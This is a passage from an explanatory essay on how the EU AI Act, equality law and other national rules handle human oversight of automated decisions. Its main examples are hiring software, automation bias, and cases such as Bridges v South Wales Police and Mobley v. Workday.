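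Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated. An applicant can use it even if a recruiter read the score and then made the choice. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that it may have limited practical effect because the GDPR contains an equivalent right.

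Assuming that all these articles applied, the duties in the hiring case would look like this:

| Stage | Software company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Designs the interface, override and stop functions; identifies oversight measures for the employer | Chooses and supports competent overseers; informs workers where required; assesses the impact on rights if Article 27 applies |
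| During screening | Monitors the product's performance across its customers | Follows the instructions; monitors the system; keeps logs; tells applicants that it uses the system |
| If a risk appears | Investigates and corrects the system | Suspends use; informs the provider and the authority |
| After a rejection | Has no direct duty to explain the decision to the applicant | Explains the software's role and the main elements of the decision on request |

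None of these duties requires anyone to look at the rejected CV again. An explanation might reveal a mistake and help the applicant bring a claim under another law, but Article 86 does not entitle them to a new decision.

Most of the table also describes rules that do not apply yet, since Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for these high-risk duties. It is unclear whether the delay affects Article 86. Before the July amendments, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page listed it as applying from 2 August 2026. The postponement described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the rules for classifying those systems.

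### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14, which requires that overseers be kept aware of automation bias, is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find no explanation in its drafting history for why it names only this one. The wording was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The European Parliament mentioned experiments in which people trusted AI more than their own judgement, but the recitals of the final Act do not discuss this evidence.

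Their main objection is that the Act requires awareness of automation bias without regulating its causes. Psychologists have linked the bias to interface design, tiredness, training, workload, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for the result. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the employer controls most of the other factors. Yet Article 14 gives the awareness duty to the provider, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

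A provider might therefore add a message warning recruiters about automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much, and consider the duty fulfilled. The employer could still give each recruiter four hundred CVs to process in an afternoon, leaving them aware of the bias but without time to counter it.

Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could avoid this result by interpreting the Act more broadly. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so in their view providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. They would also read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the "training" and "support" an employer owes its overseers would include help against automation bias. This reading fits the Act's purpose, but a provider facing a large fine would object that the text refers to enabling people "to remain aware", and only so far as is appropriate and proportionate.

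A violation would also be hard to prove. One bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, because the recruiter may have had good reasons to agree with the score. Psychologists usually establish the bias through controlled experiments over many decisions, which would be expensive to recreate for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including its logs. Timestamps showing that a recruiter spent three seconds on each CV would be useful evidence.

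There may not even be an agreed correct answer to judge the recruiter against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats its hiring software as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, which suggests unfairness. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so this small sample is weak evidence about the software, and the employer might reasonably think that nothing had gone wrong.

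A recruiter could follow the provider's fairness instructions perfectly, including the 80% threshold, and still allow unlawful discrimination. Overseers must protect fundamental rights, and EU anti-discrimination law has relied less on fixed statistical thresholds than on context and judges' assessments.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that efforts to counter automation bias could go too far. A provider worried about liability might design software that constantly displays warnings that its scores may be wrong, which could lead recruiters to override good recommendations. Those mistakes would harm the employer and applicants who deserved an interview. Psychologists call the tendency to distrust algorithms, even when they are more accurate than people, *algorithm aversion*. Nobody yet knows how it interacts with automation bias. Legislators named only automation bias, which suggests that they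 worried more about people wrongly accepting a machine's advice than about people wrongly rejecting it.

Article 6(3) creates a further gap by letting providers decide for themselves that some systems in sensitive areas pose no significant risk and so are not high-risk. One ground for this exception covers software that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can give such "supporting" software too much influence, and the awareness duty does not apply once the provider classifies the system as low-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check for automation bias before they use this exception. Hiring software that profiles applicants would probably remain high-risk, because the Act excludes profiling from the exception.

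### Guidance and the European standard

The Spanish guideline goes beyond awareness. Its most distinctive recommendation is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice them. AESIA published the current version, which is not legally binding, in December 2025 as part of a pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements.

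The provider supplies this mode for test environments only, since planting errors in real cases could hurt someone. The deployer runs it before launch and again in training. In one of AESIA's examples, a system that helps officials grant social aid proposes an amount that does not match a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the error and enter the correct amount. An employer could test recruiters the same way by showing them an excellent CV with a very low score.

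This measures behaviour, so it is better evidence of effective oversight than a signed statement that someone has read a warning. However, people who know they are being tested may look more carefully than they would when busy at work, so a good result shows that recruiters can catch errors but not that they usually will. AESIA's advice to log both the system's proposal and the person's final decision helps with this, because an employer could then calculate how often recruiters override scores in real work.

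AESIA also prefers a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases. It advises against letting a system act first and having a person correct it later, because some harm to fundamental rights is difficult to reverse. This is stricter than Article 14, which requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification. If an employer followed the advice, a recruiter would have to approve each rejection. Formally, a person would decide each application, but a recruiter reviewing four hundred CVs in an afternoon might be prone to automation bias.

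Technical standards may matter more to companies than guidance does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system that complies with a harmonised standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities have to prove that it breaks the law. The presumption begins only after the Commission reviews the standard and the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it.

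Laux and Ruschemeier want to use these standards to fix the problem of awareness. They propose a clause requiring oversight to reflect current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty would develop with the evidence. The clause would cover all the relevant cognitive biases and ideally bind deployers as well as providers. The most rigorous version would require an experiment on each oversight arrangement, but they accept that legislators are unlikely to demand anything so expensive and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

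They chose standards because they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Legislators did amend it in July 2026 but left the wording on automation bias unchanged, so standards remain the more realistic route.

The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's national standards body, published the English version as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, and the German public consultation ran until 7 October. The Spanish guideline refers readers to Part 1 of the series for human oversight, but oversight has moved to Part 3 and Part 1 now covers only logging.

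The draft has DIN clauses on testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, which suggests that its drafters also consider awareness insufficient. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded overseers, limits on the risk that providers may leave to deployers, and the independence of reviewers who check biometric matches. The three main categories of measure are retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of them resembles the approval of each decision that AESIA recommends, so the Spanish regulator's advice and the European standard could lead a company to different arrangements.

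Even a good standard would not fully answer Laux and Ruschemeier's objection. DIN says the document is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service. It can require providers to warn employers about excessive workloads, but employers decide how many recruiters to hire.

### Other ways to write the rule

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 places its duties on the organisation that makes the decisions. It covers digital labour platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing companies, which use software to allocate work and evaluate the people who do it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

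Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect people, including whether they receive equal treatment, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing or abandoning the system. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

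Article 11 adds a right to an explanation, a human contact person and a review. If a driver challenges a suspension, the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

This design answers several criticisms of the AI Act. It regulates conditions that only the deployer controls, such as staffing and the fear of reprisals, and it lets the individual have a decision reviewed. The two-yearly evaluation can also reveal group disadvantages that nobody could see in one driver's file. But the scope is narrow. A driver suspended by an app has these rights, but a job applicant rejected by a supermarket's CV software does not. A manager who approves two hundred suspensions in an hour may also meet the requirement that a "human being" decide without providing the oversight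 it is meant to ensure.

Laws outside the EU tend to be less specific than the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* mentions Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries that already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions. Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, to provide for human management and supervision. It also calls for risk management and, where technically feasible, explanations of results. These duties fall on businesses that offer AI or AI-based services, so an employer that only uses purchased software may not be covered.

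Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the AI Act, it classifies systems by risk and separates the duties of providers from those of deployers. It also makes human control a general principle, including the ability to intervene in a system's decisions. A general principle can cover situations that a detailed list would miss, but it gives a recruiter little guidance on what to do with a doubtful score from an AI system.

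Brazil's AI bill, Bill 2338 of 2023, emphasizes the affected person more. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the Senate's text, people affected by high-risk systems could demand an explanation, contest a decision and obtain human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of technology. If this became law, the rejected applicant would have the right missing from the AI Act, though because of these qualifications, people could still dispute when an employer had to provide a reviewer.

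All these laws set a fixed requirement. Legislators could instead write one that changes with experience. Suppose a regulator let an AI system prescribe acne creams if a physician approved every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician would review the prescriptions after they were issued. From then on, a physician would check only a weekly sample.

The physician would start in the loop and gradually move out of it. This would concentrate expensive human attention on the period when people know least about how the system behaves, and let the regulator halt its use before many patients had used it. But small numbers can be falsely reassuring. A particular serious mistake that affected one patient in a hundred would have about a 37% chance of never occurring among the first 100. One that affected one patient in a thousand would more likely than not be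 absent from the first 500, and a weekly sample could then miss it for a long time.

That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, since most errors would be minor and a patient with a rash is likely to notice. An employer could apply the same idea by having recruiters approve the first hundred rejections and then check only samples. But a wrongly rejected applicant has no comparable sign of the error, so the employer would need to keep reading a random selection of rejected CVs for as long as it used the software.

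## The case for relying on general law

Reading a sample of rejected CVs helps an employer find errors, but it gives a rejected applicant no right to enforce. Equality law allows a rejected woman to sue if the employer's scoring puts women at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, whether the score came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a manager.

A law about AI has to define AI, which gives companies a reason to argue that their product falls outside the definition. At a UK parliamentary hearing, transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a committee member asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about an algorithm that the welfare department had used to look for benefit fraud, with discriminatory results. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or linear regression, a much older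 statistical method. The Equality Act 2010, the main anti-discrimination statute in Great Britain, applies in either case.

General rules also tend to last. The US Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. A CV score is another kind of test, and courts can apply the same reasoning to it without waiting for a new statute. By contrast, legislators had to amend the AI Act's high-risk duties before they started to apply.

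### Governments that rely on existing law

The UK government largely takes this position. Narayan told the committee that developers' liability under existing law is the same whether their technology is AI or linear regression. The government prefers regulation by sector, and in most sectors the regulator checks compliance after a product is in use. Narayan named one clear exception, the data protection rules on automated decisions, which set conditions an organisation must meet beforehand.

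Australia's government made a similar choice in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It had consulted in 2024 on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but the plan relies instead on existing, largely technology-neutral laws and the regulators that enforce them.

According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, a Microsoft executive called the British approach "a sensible start" and a Meta executive praised it as thoughtful. Their praise is weak evidence that the approach protects people, since lighter regulation also costs their companies less.

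The better argument for regulation by sector is that regulators know their fields. A medical regulator knows what a wrong insulin dose does to a patient, and an equality regulator knows how a neutral-looking rule can disadvantage a group. Janis Wong of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, accepted this advantage in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) but warned that the rules might fragment. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 UK regulators whose work touches on AI, and a rejected applicant may not know which one to contact.

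Three regulators gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). None of them can refuse approval for a new AI product. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said that the commission's work on biased systems was limited more by a lack of capacity than by a lack of powers. It can demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, but its budget has been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012.

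Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising Black faces. General law gave him a claim, but he could not have afforded to bring it without the Commission's support.

Relying on existing law also requires someone to check that it covers everything. A member of the committee asked Narayan about this, and Narayan had not seen any single review of the gaps in AI regulation, though the government had looked for gaps in particular areas, such as online safety. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the final report of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and called for an AI Bill.

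### How equality law treats a score

An employer discriminates directly if its software takes sex as an input and deducts points from women. This may also be true if the software uses a perfect substitute for sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to anyone who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, swam free. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination even though the council only wanted to help pensioners.

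Most substitutes for a protected characteristic are imperfect. Some men also have employment gaps, for example, so a score that penalises gaps raises a question of indirect rather than direct sex discrimination. An employer in Britain can justify indirect sex discrimination, but generally not direct sex discrimination.

A woman who claims indirect discrimination in hiring must first identify a rule or practice that the employer applies to everyone, such as rejecting people who score below 60. She must then show that it puts women at a particular disadvantage and that it put her at that disadvantage. If she does, the employer has to show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. An aim like finding competent staff is easy to establish, so most of the argument is about whether the score identifies competent people and whether a less harmful method would work as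 well.

US law has a similar structure. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can win by identifying an equally good alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. If the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated, the applicant may challenge the process as a whole. Congress wrote that rule in 1991, but it suits a system that combines hundreds of variables.

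British law can also deal with opaque selection methods. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to become eligible for promotion. Older candidates and those from ethnic minorities failed more often, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to explain it and had to show only that the test caused the disadvantage. The employer could still defend an individual case by proving, for example, that the candidate had failed because of poor preparation. An applicant could likewise challenge a CV score without knowing how the software calculated it.

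She would still need the figures, though. In Britain and the EU, the burden of proof moves to the employer once a claimant establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination. With software, those facts usually include how other applicants fared, which only the employer or its supplier knows. *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) adds that people affected by public-sector algorithms often lack both the training data and code needed to assess them and the money to hire someone who could.

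The Court of Justice of the European Union has given claimants limited help with this. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information. An academic submission, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, goes further by proposing to reverse the burden of proof in claims of algorithmic discrimination, which would help applicants who suspect discrimination but have no statistics to support their claim.

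### A shortlist of 60 men and 42 women

Suppose an applicant does obtain the figures, and they show that the software shortlisted 60 of the 100 men who applied and 42 of the 100 women. Dividing the women's rate of 42% by the men's rate of 60% gives a ratio of 0.70, which is below the four-fifths (80%) threshold that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. The employer would have had to shortlist 48 women to meet the threshold.

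This is much stronger evidence than the same ratio would be in a group of twenty. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap this large would occur only about one time in ninety. The gap is about two and a half standard deviations, and US courts often treat two or three as significant.

The rule of thumb can also miss a real difference. If the software shortlisted 600 of 1,000 men and 510 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85 and the employer would pass. But the gap would be about four standard deviations, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

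A low ratio does not show why the gap exists. Perhaps 80 of the men and 56 of the women had a forklift licence, and the software shortlisted three-quarters of the people with a licence and nobody else. That would produce exactly 60 men and 42 women, even though the software treated licensed men and women alike.

The employer can use this explanation to rebut an accusation of direct discrimination, but not one of indirect discrimination, because the licence requirement is a neutral rule that disadvantages women. The employer could easily justify the requirement for a forklift driver but would struggle to justify it for a payroll clerk, so the same ratio of 0.70 could be lawful for one job and unlawful for another. Equal rates would not prove fairness either, because if the women who applied were better qualified on average, a ratio of 1.00 could mean that the software had marked them down.

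### Whether a recruiter's approval is a defence

A recruiter's approval of every rejection is not in itself a defence for the employer. An employer is responsible for what its staff do at work, and a recruiter who rejects everyone below 60 is applying the practice that the applicant is challenging. The employer also cannot blame the software, because it is not a legal person. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

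The recruiters' work can still matter as evidence. If they read every CV before seeing the score and often disagreed with it, the employer could argue that the score did not cause the gap. The applicant would then have to challenge the recruiters' own choices. Recruiters could also have narrowed the gap if they regularly overrode low scores that the software gave good candidates because of a career break. An employer making either argument would need records of what its recruiters did.

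Under US law, an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory test by correcting the numbers later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted enough of those who passed to produce a balanced result. The Supreme Court held that the final balance was no defence, because the law protects each person the test excluded. Similarly, an employer that let software reject too many women could not defend itself by having recruiters favour the women who remained.

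An employer may also be liable for deliberate discrimination even when the person who reviewed the decision was unbiased. *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) concerned an army reservist whose supervisors were hostile to military service. A personnel executive who did not share their hostility reviewed his file and fired him, relying partly on the supervisors' reports. The Supreme Court held that the executive's own review did not automatically protect the hospital from liability.

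British law is less clear. In *Reynolds v CLFIS* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager who acts in good faith on a colleague's biased report does not directly discriminate, although the report itself may be discriminatory. An employer could try to extend this to a recruiter who trusted a biased score. However, unlike a colleague, software has no motives, and the employer chose to rely on the score. The employer's argument would also not defeat a claim of indirect discrimination, which does not depend on motive.

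### Bridges v South Wales Police

The most important British ruling on human review and equality law concerns the police. Under the *public sector equality duty* in section 149 of the Equality Act, public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they carry out their functions. The duty goes beyond the ordinary ban on discrimination, because an authority can breach it without discriminating against anyone.

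The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) reports that South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras scanned up to 50 faces a second, and software compared them with a watchlist that typically held 400 to 800 people. The software automatically deleted images that didn't match. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

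Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in Cardiff twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer stopped him. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he challenged the scheme under the right to private life, data protection law and the equality duty. The High Court rejected the whole claim in 2019, and Bridges appealed.

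In arguing that they had met the equality duty, the police relied partly on a rule that two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act on a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The High Court found this "failsafe" persuasive. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the High Court also noted that Bridges's expert had not said whether such a check could deal with bias in the software.

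The Court of Appeal held that the failsafe did not discharge the duty, for three reasons. The duty concerns the process an authority must follow, so a safeguard in the eventual decision could not replace the enquiries the police should have made. People also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and judges in criminal trials have long had to warn juries about this. Finally, the failsafe did not address Bridges's complaint that the police had never found out whether their software was biased.

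The police also had statistics from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false. The false alerts included 84 of the 102 for women (82%) and 124 of the 188 for men (66%). The officer linked some of the false alerts for women to two people on the watchlist who had very generic features, and concluded that he had seen no bias.

The Court of Appeal did not accept this as an answer, because nobody knew how many men and women had passed the cameras. If the police had scanned 50,000 of each, the software would have produced one false alert for every 403 men and one for every 595 women, so it would have wrongly flagged men more often. If they had scanned 80,000 men and 20,000 women, it would have produced one false alert for every 645 men and one for every 238 women. The officer's figures are consistent with both. The data needed to settle the question no longer existed,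 because the police deleted unmatched faces to protect privacy.

Only the manufacturer's assurances remained. A senior employee said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but refused to give details, citing commercial confidentiality. As Maxwell and Tomlinson explain, the judges held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier and had to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not biased.

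The High Court had seen no reason to think that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal said that this put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make authorities look for problems they might otherwise miss. The duty required only reasonable steps. Bridges also won because the rules gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, and because the police's data protection assessment was deficient. He lost on proportionality, and the police did not appeal.

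*Bridges* is good evidence for defenders of general law. The judges required checks before and during use, under a statute that does not mention AI. This counts against the objection from supporters of AI-specific rules that general law acts only after someone has suffered harm. The claimant also did not have to prove that the software was biased, and there was no clear evidence that it was. Maxwell and Tomlinson find similar reasoning in *Ewert v Canada* (2018). An Indigenous prisoner successfully challenged psychological risk assessments because the prison service had never checked whether they worked for Indigenous people, despite its general duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information.

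The ruling helps the job applicant only if the employer is a public authority. A supermarket has no equality duty under section 149 and need not investigate its software before using it, although it takes a legal risk if it doesn't. The duty also requires only due regard, so a police force that tested its software properly could comply and still choose a scheme that many people dislike.

### Mobley v. Workday

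Another objection to general law is that a lawsuit against one employer doesn't stop the supplier from selling the same product to everyone else. *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, may weaken that objection. Derek Mobley says he was rejected for jobs at more than 100 employers after applying through Workday's recruitment software. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

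Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed another basis for liability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since Workday did not recruit candidates for employers. But federal law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 the court held that Workday could plausibly be one because its customers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to the complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied.

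In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. It reasoned that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025).

Software may make group discrimination claims easier. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women were not allowed to sue together, largely because individual managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion. If one system scores everyone, applicants have a better argument that they share a complaint. By the same reasoning, an employer whose recruiters exercise real discretion over each score may more easily resist a group claim, even if the recruiters do nothing to reduce discrimination.

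In two 2026 rulings, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the case against Workday to proceed. In March, she held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute (HR Dive, 2026), although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot. In June, she allowed a claim that the software screened out disabled people by using signs of disability such as employment gaps (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let applicants outside California continue their claims under that state's law, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there.

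Workday denies discriminating. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse permission for further class actions on race, sex, age and disability. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also argues that customers choose which features to use and how to configure them. Mills reports that a hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027.

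So far the court has decided only which claims may proceed, and nobody has proved that the software discriminates. If Workday persuades the court that its customers made the decisions, it may not be liable as their agent, but the customers would remain liable. If Mobley wins, a single case could affect a product that more than 11,500 organisations use, which would give suppliers much the same incentive to test their products as a duty on providers would.

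Such cases are rare, even though surveys cited by Claims Journal found that more than 80% of US employers used AI tools in hiring. Experts say few people sue partly because applicants don't know that an employer used AI and partly because suing over new technology is complex. Mobley could also infer a pattern from over a hundred rejections, which someone who applies for three jobs cannot do.

The US government has also withdrawn much of its support for this kind of claim. The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directs federal agencies to give enforcement of that liability low priority. In September 2025 the EEOC instructed its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed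 its disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991. Applicants can therefore still sue, as Mobley's case shows, and states can enforce their own laws. But a federal agency is now unlikely to investigate the 0.70 shortlist on an applicant's behalf. She would have to find a lawyer willing to pay for the statistical analysis, and lawyers have more reason to take a case with 15,000 claimants than one with a single claimant and 58 rejected women.

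## The case against relying on human reviewers

An applicant who cannot find a lawyer relies on the recruiter who sees her score to notice if it is wrong. Sceptics think this reliance is misplaced, for two reasons that people often confuse. Some argue that reviewers mostly cannot do what the law requires, so requiring them makes a bad system look safe. Others argue that a good system may treat applicants better than a recruiter would, in which case requiring a human decision makes applicants worse off.

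### Oversight as false assurance

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight when governments use algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills, and eight are official guidance. The other ten are manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare, which Green included because the tools were controversial. The collection is a good guide to what policymakers ask of reviewers, but not a representative sample.

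Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Green's criticism therefore applies to a recruiter looking at one score, but not to an analyst studying a month of scores.

Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions. Green objects that this changes nothing for most high-stakes public decisions, because an official already has the final say. Green also argues that in other cases an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone to sign off. Twelve of the twenty also let people ask for human intervention after a decision, but this helps only those who know about the right and have the means to use it.

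Fourteen documents emphasise discretion, meaning that the system advises and an official decides. Green replies that officials tend to override the advice in the wrong cases. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the system, weigh all the relevant information themselves, and have the authority to disagree. Many judges and officials already have that authority, and Green cites experiments in which explanations and training did not reliably make reviewers better at catching mistakes.

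Green thinks human oversight is worse than useless as a safeguard, because it leads people to accept systems they would otherwise question more closely. The main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew the scores might be inaccurate or biased, so it required a list of these concerns to accompany each one and trusted judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

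Green finds this reasoning circular. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at it if it may not change any. In Green's view, a court that did not trust the software should have demanded better software or kept it out of sentencing. Likewise, Green argues that any agency that expects its staff to override a system often should fix the system or stop using it.

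This argument goes too far for systems that fail rarely and in recognisable ways. If hiring software gives a score of zero whenever it cannot open a CV, a recruiter can easily spot the problem, so the employer need not abandon the software. The argument is more convincing where the reviewer has no better way of judging the case than the system does.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than simply removing the reviewers. An agency would have to justify a high-stakes system in writing before adopting it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since Green considers some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, unjust even when accurate. It would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

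| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that people and the algorithm can work together. It would run experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who will use the system, and keep monitoring overrides after launch. Green would presume that oversight does not work until the agency proves otherwise. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that requires city departments to get the city council's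 approval before using surveillance technology.

A ministry could follow this procedure for its CV software. A supermarket has no council to approve its report, so if Green's idea were applied to private employers, a regulator or a works council would have to approve their reports.

### Blame and "humanwashing"

Green also argues that oversight duties shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, and told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet the chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green treats this error rate as a reason to ban the software, whereas the Court of Justice of the European Union saw a comparably high rate in the airline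 passenger case as a reason to insist on human review.

The researcher M.C. Elish calls someone in the detective's position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a 2017 accident that fits the idea, in which an American destroyer, the USS John McCain, collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering by accident. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

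Employers remain liable for discrimination in hiring, but they can fire a recruiter over a rejection that their software made likely and keep using the software. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase "human in the loop" is part of the problem. They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company advertises a product's environmental virtues and leaves out its damage. In engineering, the phrase described a real loop in which sensors on a remotely controlled machine sent information to an operator, whose instructions travelled back to the machine. Hiring software has no such return path, since a CV goes in and a rejection goes out to someone else.

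Keeping a colleague "in the loop" ordinarily means only keeping them informed. A company can therefore say that a recruiter who receives a daily list of rejections is "in the loop", and let its customers imagine that the recruiter controls the rejections. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They consider the claim likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect.

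Their argument is about language, and they do not measure how often companies mislead people in this way. The GDPR does give companies a motive, because its restriction applies only to solely automated decisions. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement.

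### When the machine decides better

The arguments above are compatible with wanting a competent human to decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asks what would justify such a right. The question applies only to decisions that machines could feasibly make. Huq takes these to be decisions that are made in large numbers and leave enough past data for good predictions. Hiring, welfare and bail decisions qualify, but many matters that courts settle at trial do not.

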